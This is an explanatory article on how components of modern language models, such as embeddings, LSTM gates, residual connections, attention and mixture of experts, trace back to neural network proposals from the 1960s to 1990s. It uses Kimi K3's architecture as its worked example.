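# Old neural network ideas revived at scale decades after they were proposed

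## What a current language model contains and when its parts were proposed

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. These models are artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends far more on billions of adjustable numbers than on hand-written rules. Researchers published early versions of many of the models' parts between the 1960s and the 1990s, mostly demonstrating them on very small problems. The parts came into wide use only after about 2012, once graphics processors and internet-sized datasets had made large networks practical. Some researchers take this history as a hint that the parts today's systems still lack may also be in print already.

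### Layers, weights and training

A neural network is a chain of layers. The simplest kind of layer takes a list of numbers (a vector) $x$, multiplies it by a table of numbers $W$, adds another list $b$, and applies a simple function $f$, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero:

$$y = f(Wx + b)$$

The entries of $W$ and $b$ are the weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. The numbers in $x$ and $y$ are activations, which the network computes for the present input and which are gone when the input changes. So a model's long-term knowledge is in its weights, and whatever it holds about the conversation in front of it is in its activations. (Several of the old proposals blur this line on purpose.)

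Training uses gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Backpropagation finds all these directions in one pass by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the first layer.

A language model trains on text that software has split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every position, the model gives a probability to each possible next token. The error is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next in the text.

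Text comes in sequences, and the older way to handle a sequence is a recurrent network. It reads one token at a time and carries a state $s$, a fixed-size set of activations, from each step to the next:

$$s_t = f(W s_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token's vector, and $U$ is a second table of weights. Everything the network retains about a long document has to fit into $s$. In this form, the steps also have to run one after another, which wastes hardware that can do thousands of multiplications at once. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, replaced the state with a separate record of every earlier token. It uses all of these records to process each new token, so the amount of computation rises steeply as the text gets longer. The newest models often use both methods.

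### One token's path through Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released its weights in July 2026. It is a good example because Moonshot published its design, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their leading models, and because it is not far behind those models in performance. In Moonshot's own tests, it trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beats the other models compared. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them, just under 4%, for each token.

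Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is on the". The model has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, and for each of them it stores an embedding, a learned vector of 7,168 numbers. Together, the embeddings contain around 1.2 billion weights, more than many entire models of the late 2010s. The embedding for the last "the" then passes through 93 layers.

In a specification like this one, "layer" means a whole transformer block, which has two halves. The attention half moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "the" can pick up something from "kettle". The feed-forward half works on each token's vector by itself. In the 2017 design each half adds its result to the vector it received (leaving out some rescaling steps):

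$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{FeedForward}(h')$$

The two additions, called residual connections, mean that a layer only has to learn a change to the vector. Kimi K3 differs from the plain version in its attention, feed-forward half and additions.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists two kinds of attention layer. Of the 93 layers, 24 use gated latent attention, a form of the usual look-back in which the model stores a compressed record of each token and a gate (a computed multiplier, usually between 0 and 1) controls how much of the result passes on. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which is closer to a recurrent network because it folds the past into a memory of fixed size. It writes in only the difference between the new value and the one already stored, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains for another model that uses the same component.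 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that gated latent attention is used at layers 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 92, and at layer 93.

The model mixes the two kinds of layer mostly to save memory. According to the developers of SGLang, software for running such models, a version of Kimi K3 with the full look-back in all 93 layers would need 105 kilobytes of storage per token of context, while the real one needs 27. At the model's limit of a million tokens, that is roughly 105 gigabytes instead of 27. The recurrent layers also encode word order, so the model has no separate encoding of position.

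Kimi K3 uses a mixture of experts in the second half of the block. All but one of its layers contain 896 small feed-forward networks, called routed experts, and a router that scores them and sends each token to 16. Two more experts process every token. These experts make up almost the entire model. Each has about 33 million weights, judging by the widths on the model card and assuming the three weight tables usual for this type of expert. With 896 routed experts in each of 92 layers, the total is about 2.7 trillion weights. Processing the word "kettle" uses a small fraction of them.

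A plain residual connection adds every layer's output to one running sum. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a replacement called Attention Residuals, which lets a layer retrieve selectively from earlier layers. In effect, the model applies attention across its own layers as well as across the text. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calls this the only new component that does not serve efficiency. It adds about 4% overhead in training and 2% in use. The technical report found a consistent improvement, which Raschka describes as slight.

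After layer 93, the model turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, which are positive numbers that sum to one. Software picks a token (ideally "stove"), appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

Moonshot says the new design, together with better data and training methods, gives about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its previous model, Kimi K2. It gives only this combined figure, which doesn't show how much any single part contributes. Raschka considers Kimi K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot had released the year before. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. This model keeps the 69 delta layers and limits the other 24 to looking back at no more than 2,048 selected positions per step. The Tribune's *Chinas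 Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* adds that Moonshot used much more computing in the later stages of its training.

Other laboratories use mostly the same parts. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. The model keeps the basic architecture of the 2017 transformer and uses mixture-of-experts layers. It modifies the residual connections in a different way, by running several parallel streams instead of the original's single stream.

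### When the parts first appeared

The early versions came from several fields. Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson were statisticians, Rudolf Kalman was a control theorist, and Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff were electrical engineers who built adaptive circuits at Stanford. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, who trained as a psychologist, showed a network learning vectors for people and relationships. In 1991 he proposed mixtures of experts with Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Steven Nowlan. Jürgen Schmidhuber published work on fast weights, which a network rewrites while it reads, and on world models, which learn to predict what will happen next so that an agent can try out plans in them. He and his student Sepp Hochreiter also designed the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates.

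| Modern component | Earliest version usually cited | Year | First shown on | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned word vectors (embeddings) | Hinton's family-tree network | 1986 | Completing statements about who is related to whom in two small families | about 2013 |
| Gates | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's LSTM | 1997 | Artificial sequences with long gaps between cause and effect | about 2014 |
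| Residual connections | The additive memory cell of the same LSTM | 1997 | The same artificial sequences | about 2016 |
| Attention | Nadaraya's and Watson's kernel regression | 1964 | Estimating a smooth curve from scattered data | 2016–2018 |
| Fast-weight memory (linear attention) | Schmidhuber's network that writes the weights of a second network | 1991 | Short artificial sequences | 2025–2026 |
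| Delta rule | Widrow and Hoff's adaptive circuit | 1960 | Sorting small on–off patterns | 2025–2026, as a memory inside language models |
| Linear recurrence (state-space models) | Kalman's filter | 1960 | Estimating and predicting noisy signals | 2024–2026 |
| Mixture of experts | Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton's gated experts | 1991 | Telling vowels apart in recorded speech | 2023–2025 |
| World model | Schmidhuber's paired model and controller | 1990 | Balancing a simulated pole | Research use since about 2018; not a standard part of language models |

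Almost every entry in the second column has a competing candidate. For example, Hinton worked on fast weights in the 1980s, and others had written about the idea before him. The last column is even less precise, because there is no official date when a component became standard.

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the parts of new models, most of them with public weights, so it provides a rough check on the recent rows. Of the 23 models it dates to October or November 2026, 18 use a mixture of experts. Only five contain linear recurrent layers, three with the delta rule and two with a state-space design called Mamba. Expert layers are therefore standard in open models. "Wide use" somewhat overstates adoption of the delta rule, which a few serious laboratories use but most so far do not.

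With that allowance, the waits run from a little under twenty years to about sixty-five.

### What counts as a revival

Here, "revival" means the wide use of an idea long after its first publication, whether or not the later authors knew of it. The dates alone don't show whether someone rediscovered a forgotten paper or unknowingly duplicated it, and only rediscovery shows that reading old papers is useful.

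Almost all of the old ideas were altered when they were revived. An enabling change is an addition, absent from the original proposal, without which the revived version would not work at scale. For mixture of experts, that change was running only some of the experts on each input. The 1991 system ran all of its experts on every input and blended their answers, which is practical with a handful of experts. Kimi K3 runs 16 of 896. If it used all of its weights for every token, each token would take about 27 times as much arithmetic, and there would be little reason to build the model this way. More data and faster chips are not enabling changes in this sense, since they help new designs as well as old ones. Running an old design again can test whether they would have been enough for it.

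A dormant idea is a published idea that is not widely used but that somebody still argues for. Examples include proposals from the 1980s and 1990s for networks that keep learning new things without forgetting old ones. The weights of Kimi K3 and its competitors do not change during conversations.

The date of an idea depends on how loosely one describes it, and attention is the most extreme case. An average in which similar items count for more dates from 1964. A network that learns which words of a sentence to look at while it translates dates from 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio built one. Stacked attention layers with no recurrence date from the transformer of 2017, which was in wide use within about a year. Depending on the description, attention therefore took either half a century or about a year to come into wide use. The age of the ideas in Kimi K3 as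 a whole also depends on the description. The newsletter arxiviq, in *Kimi K3*, traces the model only to recent work, such as Mamba-2, Gated Delta Networks and DeepSeek's earlier models. That lineage and the table above are both accurate, but they differ in how closely an earlier idea must match a later one to count as the same idea.

A workable standard for dating a part of a language model is to describe the old idea only as specifically as the original paper did, in enough detail that a reader at the time could have built it, and then to list the enabling changes that separate it from the version in use. A long list, or one that includes a hard change, means that the old paper contained less of the current method than its date suggests. Looser descriptions make everything old, even though nobody could have built a language model from a paper on curve-fitting. If the description is too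 narrow, every small modification counts as a new invention and nothing can be called a revival.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as capable people. The table alone cannot show whether the missing parts of AGI have already been published, because it contains only ideas that came back, and nobody has counted the proposals from the same decades that never proved useful. Some paper from 1991 may well outline a mechanism that a future system will need. It is much harder to say whether anyone could identify that paper beforehand and how long the enabling changes would then take, both of which bear on when AGI might arrive.

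## Predicting words from learned vectors, 1986 to GPT

Kimi K3 processes a token by first looking up its embedding. The technique goes back to *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986), which trained a network with a few hundred weights on facts about two invented families.

### Hinton's family-tree network

One family was English and the other Italian. Each had twelve members, and the two trees had the same shape. Hinton expressed the facts as triples of a person, a relationship and a second person, such as (Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer). Twelve relationships, from father to niece, gave 104 triples. The network received the first two items of a triple and had to produce the third.

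Each person had one input unit, which was on for that person and off for everyone else. In this code all pairs of people are equally different, so it gives no clue that Colin and Charlotte are siblings. All 24 input units connected to the same six hidden units. When only Colin's unit is on, the signal reaching those six units is just the six weights on his connections:

$$W e_{\text{Colin}} = \text{Colin's column of } W$$

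Here $e_{\text{Colin}}$ is a list of 23 zeros and a single 1. The six weights are Colin's embedding, and backpropagation adjusted them along with all the others. (Modern software skips the multiplication and reads out the column.) Six more hidden units encoded the relationship in the same way. The signals then passed through a layer of twelve units and a layer of six to 24 output units, again one per person. The published layout implies 576 connections in total.

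Hinton trained the network on 100 of the triples, going through them 1,500 times, and then examined what the six units for people encoded. One separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others did not encode nationality, so Colin and his Italian counterpart Alfonso had very similar vectors. Another unit encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle one, and another encoded the branch of the family. The input didn't label generations or branches, but the network learned them because they help predict the answer. For example, if Colin is in the youngest generation, his aunt must be in the middle one. Hinton was at first surprised that none of the six units encoded sex, but each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex isn't needed.

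He then tested the network on the four triples he had held back, in two runs with different random starting weights, and it got all four right in one run and three in the other. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the *Nature* paper that made backpropagation widely known, mentions only a perfect score. Eight test answers are weak evidence, and the method generalised poorly when many more triples were missing from the training set. But the test was harder than it looks, because the first person in each test triple had appeared only with other answers in training. A method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would therefore have done very badly.

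### How close it was to a language model

According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton argued in June 2025 that today's large models, such as ChatGPT and its competitors, can be seen as descendants of this network, a "tiny language model from 1985". He had already linked the network to word prediction in 2012, before such models existed, when his online course covered the family trees in a lecture called *Learning to predict the next word*.

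Both networks turn each symbol into a learned vector, combine the vectors in further layers, and predict a missing item. Training then uses the prediction error to adjust the vectors and the layers together. Neither network keeps a list of the sentences it has seen.

The 1986 network also differed greatly from a modern language model. In a footnote to the paper, Hinton wrote that he would have preferred a network that could fill in any one of the three items. Predicting only the last item, the feature that most resembles next-word prediction, was a way to save computing time, because a bigger network would have learned more slowly. The network's outputs also did not form a probability distribution. Colin has two aunts, for example, and the network had to switch on the units for both, whereas a language model would divide its probability between them. The network did not use text, and it had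 exactly two input slots, each with its own weights, so it could not have read a longer sequence.

In another footnote, Hinton pointed out that words such as "bank" are ambiguous, so a network has to use the whole phrase to work out what each word means. He expected this process to be far more complex than his simulation. Current models do this mostly in the layers between the embeddings and the output, and the 1986 paper contains no design for those layers.

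*Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024) quotes Hinton as saying that the model "wasn't introduced as a technology for doing language" and that he meant it as a theory of how people learn what words mean. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, doubts that even Hinton had the whole picture at the time. It is therefore fair to call the model an ancestor of the embedding table, which a reader in 1986 could have built from the paper more or less as it exists today, but generous to call it an ancestor of the rest of the language model.

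### Elman's recurrent network and a neural text compressor

The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman removed the fixed slots by using a recurrent network, described in *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990). The network carried a copy of its hidden activations from each word to the next. The same weights therefore handled every word, and the context could in principle stretch back indefinitely.

Elman used a small program to generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", and trained a network to predict the next word. According to *Tracing Back to the Origins* (2023), a blog post that walks through the experiment, the sentences formed a single stream of 27,534 words, each word had a code of 31 numbers, and the network had 150 hidden units.

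Elman's network could not often predict the next word correctly, since many verbs can follow "woman". Elman was more interested in its hidden activations. When he grouped words by the activations they produced, nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. The input codes contained no information about these categories, so the network had learned them from word order alone. In a companion experiment, the network read letters with no spaces between the words. Its prediction error fell over the course of each word and jumped at the start of the next.

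Elman's experiments were about learning, and he did not try to compete with practical language software. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil came closer to that in 1996, when they used a neural network to compress text. Their network read the preceding few characters and gave a probability to each possible next one. A coding program then assigned short codes to probable characters and long codes to improbable ones. Ideally a character with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/64 takes six, so better predictions produce smaller files. On short newspaper articles, their method compressed better than the Lempel–Ziv algorithms behind the standard tool gzip, but it was about a thousand times slower.

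### The 2003 model and its rival

Practical systems of the time, such as speech recognisers, used n-gram models, usually trigram models. A trigram model counts how often each word followed each pair of words in the training text and turns the counts into probabilities. With a vocabulary of 17,964 words there are 5.8 trillion possible triples, and almost none of them occur in any training text. When a triple is missing, the model has to fall back on counts for pairs or single words.

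Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, objected that n-gram models ignore similarity between words. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should make a model assign a higher probability to "A dog was running in a room", but it doesn't do this for an n-gram model because the two sentences share almost no word sequences. If similar words such as "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, a smooth function of those vectors will give the two sentences similar probabilities.

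Their network looks up a vector $C(w)$ for each of the $n-1$ preceding words and joins these end to end into one long vector $x$. It then computes a score $y_i$ for every word $i$ in the vocabulary and applies a softmax:

$$x = \big(C(w_{t-1}), \ldots, C(w_{t-n+1})\big)$$

$$y = b + Wx + U\tanh(d + Hx)$$

$$P(w_t = i \mid w_{t-1}, \ldots, w_{t-n+1}) = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

The function $\tanh$ squeezes each hidden value into the range from −1 to 1. The term $Wx$ is an optional shortcut from the word vectors to the output. Training adjusts the word vectors and all the other weights together to raise the probability of the words that actually came next. Bengio and colleagues credited the idea of learned vectors to Hinton and Elman and cited the text compressor as related work, so their link to the earlier research is documented.

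They compared the models by perplexity, which is still a standard measure. It is the geometric average of one divided by the probability that the model gave to each word that occurred:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{P(w_t \mid \text{earlier words})}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a model gives the four words of a test text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The inverses multiply to 2 × 4 × 8 × 4 = 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, which is the model's perplexity on this text. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Giving a very low probability to a word that does appear raises perplexity sharply. If the third probability had been 1/2048 instead of 1/8, the perplexity would have been 16. A single zero would make it infinite, which is why n-gram models need their fallback rules.

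Bengio and colleagues used the Brown corpus, which is a mixture of American books and articles, and a collection of Associated Press news from 1995 and 1996.

| | Brown corpus | AP News |
|---|---|---|
| Words of training text | 800,000 | about 14 million |
| Vocabulary | 16,383 | 17,964 |
| Test perplexity, basic trigram model | 336 | 132 |
| Test perplexity, best n-gram model | 312 | 117 |
| Test perplexity, neural network averaged with the trigram model | 252 | 109 |

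The best n-gram model's perplexity was 24% higher than the network's on the Brown corpus and about 8% higher on the news. Using four preceding words instead of two improved the network but not the n-gram models. The network's winning scores, however, came from hybrids that averaged its probabilities with the trigram model's. Averaging always helped, apparently because the two kinds of model made their mistakes in different places. The best perplexity for a network by itself on the Brown corpus was 268.

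The larger experiment took about three weeks on 40 processors to make only five passes through the text. About 99.7% of the arithmetic was in the output layer, which had to score all 17,964 words to produce one probability, whereas an n-gram model looks the probability up.

### Why counting kept its lead

N-gram models stayed dominant for roughly another ten years, largely because they took so much less computation to train. Anyone with more text could improve an n-gram model just by counting the word sequences in it. In 2007 a Google team under Thorsten Brants did so with up to two trillion words for machine translation. At the speed of the 2003 experiment, a single pass through that much text would have taken Bengio's cluster about 1,600 years. The neural network learned more from each sentence, but an n-gram model could be trained on far more text. The network's smaller advantage on the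 news corpus also suggested that the gap might shrink as the text grew, though the corpora differed in other ways and training on the news had stopped early.

In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov, then a doctoral student in Brno, and his colleagues trained what they called an Elman network as a language model for speech recognition. It had a softmax output, a realistic vocabulary and far more training text than Elman's, but its recurrent core was the one from 1990. A mixture of several such networks had around half the perplexity of a strong n-gram model. On one standard test, the speech recogniser made about 18% fewer word errors with the networks than with an n-gram model trained on the same data. Elman's design thus worked twenty years later with fairly small changes, although its memory still faded over long stretches of text, a problem that the LSTM's gates reduce.

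In 2013 Mikolov, by then at Google, went in the opposite direction with word2vec. This program drops the hidden layer and with it the ambition to be a good language model. Its only product is the table of word vectors. In one version, each word's vector has to predict the words around it on both sides. To avoid scoring the whole vocabulary, a later refinement asks the model only to tell a real neighbour $c$ of the word $w$ from a few random words $r_1, \ldots, r_k$, by maximising

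$$\log \sigma(u_c \cdot v_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-u_{r_i} \cdot v_w)$$

Here $v_w$ is the word's vector, the $u$ vectors belong to the candidate neighbours, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. With five random words, each prediction needs six scores instead of many thousands. In 2003, Bengio and colleagues had already listed updating only a subset of the output words as future work. Mikolov's team could learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

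The vectors became famous for their arithmetic. A search near the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" finds "queen", provided it excludes those three words. Like Hinton's units for generation and nationality, these regularities came from prediction alone. Embeddings came into wide use when researchers began to download ready-made vectors and use them as the first layer of their own systems. A training objective that needed less computation made this possible. But each word still had a single vector, so "bank" had the same one in a passage about a river as in a financial report.

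### What the GPT models kept and changed

OpenAI's first GPT model, which Alec Radford and colleagues published in 2018, maximises

$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1})$$

where the $u$'s are tokens and $k$ is the length of the context. Except for the symbols and an additional penalty on large weights, Bengio and colleagues had maximised the same quantity in 2003. GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) kept it. It is also the main objective in the first and longest stage of training for current chatbots, which then go through further stages that reward good answers.

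GPT replaced the network between the input vectors and the prediction with a transformer. Its attention layers could distinguish the senses of "bank" because the vector that leaves the last layer depends on the whole preceding text. GPT also split rare words into pieces, so it didn't need the single "unknown" symbol that replaced them in the 2003 model.

| Model | Year | Context | Weights | Training material |
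|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's family trees | 1986 | 2 items | 576 | 100 triples |
| Elman's network | 1990 | no fixed limit | about 32,000 | 27,534 words |
| Bengio and colleagues, AP News | 2003 | 5 words | about 12 million | 14 million words |
| GPT | 2018 | 512 tokens | 117 million | about 7,000 books |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1,024 tokens | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 tokens | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens |

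Most of the growth was in the middle of the network. In the 2003 news model, the hidden layer had only about 30,000 of the 12 million weights, and nearly all the rest were in the word vectors and the output layer. In GPT-3, the output layer does less than half a percent of the arithmetic, and by this measure the word vectors, the old part of the design, had become a very small part of the network.

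It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to the transformer and how much to size. *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* scaled up the 2003 design on modern hardware and found that it did much better than expected on word-level tests. It had a lower perplexity than a basic transformer when both saw only a short context. So the old design had lacked computing power as well as ideas, though a fixed window of joined vectors becomes unwieldy over thousands of words.

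Researchers also began to use language models differently. Earlier models had mostly helped speech recognisers or translation systems choose between candidate sentences. Radford and colleagues trained GPT on books and then briefly on labelled examples of each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. With GPT-2, they tried skipping the second step and presenting the task as text to continue. GPT-3 could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its input, such as English words with their French translations, without any change to its weights. The papers from 1986 to 2003 do not propose this use of a language model. It may be the largest addition to their ideas, and it required no new training objective.

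### N-gram lookup inside a large model

N-gram tables have recently made a partial return. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) from Peking University and DeepSeek argue that transformers waste computation on fixed phrases. A transformer can use several early layers to assemble a name that spans several tokens, although a table could supply the result in one step. Their module, Engram, adds such a table.

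At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens, the last three and so on up to a set limit. It first merges trivial variants, such as upper and lower case. A hash function, which turns any sequence into a row number, then picks rows from large tables of learned vectors. Several hash functions run side by side, because different phrases sometimes land on the same row. The rows together form a memory vector $e$, which is the same wherever the phrase occurs. A gate compares it with the network's current vector $h$, which reflects the wider context:

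$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h) \cdot \text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha \, W_V e$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors and "norm" rescales them. If the stored phrase doesn't fit the context, $\alpha$ falls towards zero and little of the memory gets through. The network then applies a small smoothing step and adds the result to the residual stream. Only the lookup by recent words comes from the classic n-gram model. The table holds trained vectors instead of counts, and a gate inside the network replaces the fixed half-and-half average that Bengio and colleagues used in 2003.

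Cheng and colleagues compared models with the same total number of parameters and the same amount of arithmetic per token, varying how they divided the inactive parameters between experts and table. Giving 20–25% of the inactive parameters to the table worked best. In a model of about 10 billion parameters, this lowered the error from 1.7248 to 1.7109, which corresponds to a drop in perplexity of about 1.4%. The gains on benchmark tasks look bigger. A 27-billion-parameter version beat its pure mixture-of-experts counterpart by 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. In a test of finding several items in a long text, it scored 97.0, compared with 84.2 for the counterpart. The researchers think the table helps by taking over routine work from the early layers and the attention. The developers made all these comparisons themselves.

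The lookup also adds little running time. The row numbers depend only on the input tokens, so software can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the network uses them. Storing a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed the model by less than 3%. However, models with about 60% of their inactive parameters in the table performed only as well as models without one, and models with a larger share in the table lost too much of the computation that depends on context.

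## Gated and residual connections

Engram adds its output to the residual stream, as do the attention and feed-forward layers in a transformer block. Very deep networks are extremely hard to train without such additions. Sepp Hochreiter analysed an important part of this difficulty in 1991, as a student in Munich. The 1997 LSTM already had a path that carried information forward by addition.

### Why gradients vanish

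To work out how an early step affected the final error, backpropagation multiplies together the effects of all the steps in between. Suppose that a small change in the state at each step changes the next state by 0.9 times as much. Over 100 steps the effect shrinks to

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$$

of its original size. Gradient descent then hardly adjusts the network in response to anything that happened 100 steps earlier. With a factor of 1.1, the effect would instead grow about 14,000-fold and training would become unstable. Only factors very close to 1 keep it at a usable size.

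Hochreiter worked out this factor for recurrent networks in his diploma thesis. If a unit feeds back to itself through a weight $w$, so that $s_t = f(w s_{t-1} + \text{input})$, each step contributes a factor of $w f'$, where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. At the time, $f$ was usually the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so the factor is below 1 for every positive weight smaller than 4. With a weight of 1, ten steps cut the signal to less than a millionth of its original size. Larger weights don't reliably help, because they tend to push the unit onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is almost zero.

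The thesis was in German and had few readers. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi reached a similar conclusion in a much better known 1994 paper in English. The same arithmetic applies to a feed-forward network, with layers in place of time steps. But most feed-forward networks of the early 1990s had one or two hidden layers, so the problem was far more pressing in recurrent networks, where a 1,000-word text takes 1,000 steps.

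### The LSTM's memory cell and its gates

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, simply set the factor to 1. Their network contains memory cells, each of which feeds back to itself through a connection with a fixed weight of exactly 1 and no squashing function. They called this loop the constant error carousel. In current notation, a cell's state $s_t$ and output $y_t$ are

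$$s_t = s_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t, \qquad y_t = o_t\, h(s_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the new content on offer, $h$ is a squashing function, and $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates between 0 and 1. The network computes both gates from the current input and its own previous outputs, using learned weights. Along the carousel, $s_t$ changes by exactly as much as $s_{t-1}$ does, and $1^{1000}$ is still 1. (The gates create other, indirect paths from past to present. The original training method cut off most of the error signals along these.)

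Without gates, the carousel would add every input to its memory. For example, a cell that records whether a text began with a question has to take in the first few words and ignore the next 500, which a single fixed input weight can't do. The input gate can open for the first few words and then stay nearly shut, while the output gate keeps the stored value from disturbing the rest of the network until it is useful.

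Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the design on artificial tasks with long gaps. In the adding problem, the network read a long list of random numbers, two of which were marked, and had to give their rescaled sum at the end. After training on 853,000 lists, it got all but one of 2,560 test lists right, with about 1,000 numbers per list and at least 500 steps between the second marked number and the answer. In another task, it recalled a symbol from near the start of a sequence after 1,000 steps of random distractors. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber chose new tasks partly because they had found that guessing weights at random solved several older benchmarks faster than the published learning methods.

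All of these sequences had a clear beginning and end, and the software reset the cells between them. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins examined what happens without resets in *Learning to Forget* (2000). On a continuous stream, the state of a cell that only adds can grow without limit. The squashing function $h$ then gives nearly the same output whatever the cell holds, and the memory becomes useless. They added a third gate, the forget gate $f_t$:

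$$s_t = f_t\, s_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

The forget gate lets the network clear a cell when a new episode begins. In a test with an endless stream of strings from an artificial grammar, the original LSTM almost never learned the task, while the version with forget gates succeeded in most runs once Gers and his colleagues also gradually lowered the learning rate.

However, the factor along the carousel is now $f_t$ instead of 1. If a gate stays at 0.99, the signal falls to about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps, so gradients can vanish again. This is unavoidable in a memory that can erase things, because forgetting requires a factor below 1. Gers and his colleagues initialised the weights so that the forget gate started close to 1, and the network learned when to lower it. The version with the forget gate became the standard LSTM. Google used it for machine translation from 2016, and researchers are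 still testing modernised variants.

### The same device in deep networks

By 2014 the best image-recognition networks had around 20 layers, and adding more tended to make them worse. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber took the LSTM's gates as their model and applied them to depth in *Highway Networks* (May 2015). An ordinary layer replaces its input $x$ with $H(x)$, whereas a highway layer blends the two:

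$$y = T(x) \cdot H(x) + (1 - T(x)) \cdot x$$

The gate $T(x)$ has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each number in the vector. Where that value is 0, the layer passes its input on unchanged. Srivastava and his colleagues started the gates mostly closed, so with one of their suggested settings each layer initially passes on about 95% of its input. On images of handwritten digits, ordinary networks trained well with 10 layers and badly with 50 or 100, while highway networks still trained well with 100.

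In December 2015, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun of Microsoft removed the gate altogether. Their network, ResNet, which they presented in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, uses blocks of the form

$$y = x + F(x)$$

where $F$ is usually two or three ordinary layers. They argued that a deeper network should never fit its training data worse than a shallower one, since the additional layers could just copy their input. Ordinary networks did fit worse, so gradient descent was evidently bad at finding the copying solution. In a residual block, copying only requires $F$ to output zero.

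To test this, they trained plain and residual networks with the same depth and number of weights on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows how often each network's first guess was wrong on validation images.

| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual network | 27.88% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, residual connections made almost no difference to accuracy. At 34 layers, the plain network was less accurate than its 18-layer version, while the residual network was much more accurate. The deeper plain network also had a higher error on its training images, so overfitting was not the cause. Kaiming He and his colleagues then built residual networks with up to 152 layers. A combination of several of their networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition. The correct category was missing from its top five predictions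 for 3.57% of images, compared with 6.7% for the previous year's winner.

The derivative shows what the addition does for the training signal. For one block it is

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = 1 + F'(x)$$

and for a chain of $L$ blocks,

$$\prod_{l=1}^{L} (1 + F'_l) = 1 + \sum_{l} F'_l + \text{products of two or more } F'_l$$

In a plain network, the product contains only the $F'_l$. If each of 100 layers has a slope of 0.01, the plain product is $10^{-200}$ and the residual one is about 2.7. (With vectors, the 1 becomes an identity matrix and the slopes become matrices.) The signal can still shrink despite the added 1, since slopes of −0.1 would give a factor of 0.9 per block. But each block leaves the signal nearly intact unless training changes that.

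Kaiming He and his colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients had held back their plain networks. Those networks already used batch normalisation, a rescaling of activations introduced earlier in 2015, and their gradients had a healthy size. Residual connections therefore seem to make optimisation easier in some other way as well, and the usual textbook account, that they prevent vanishing gradients, appears to give only part of the reason for ResNet's success.

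The same four researchers tested adding gates again in a follow-up paper, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016). On small photographs, a 110-layer ResNet had an error rate of 6.61%, compared with 8.70% for the best version with highway-style gates. They recommended leaving the shortcut connections unmodified, and the transformer, introduced a year later, used the same ungated sum.

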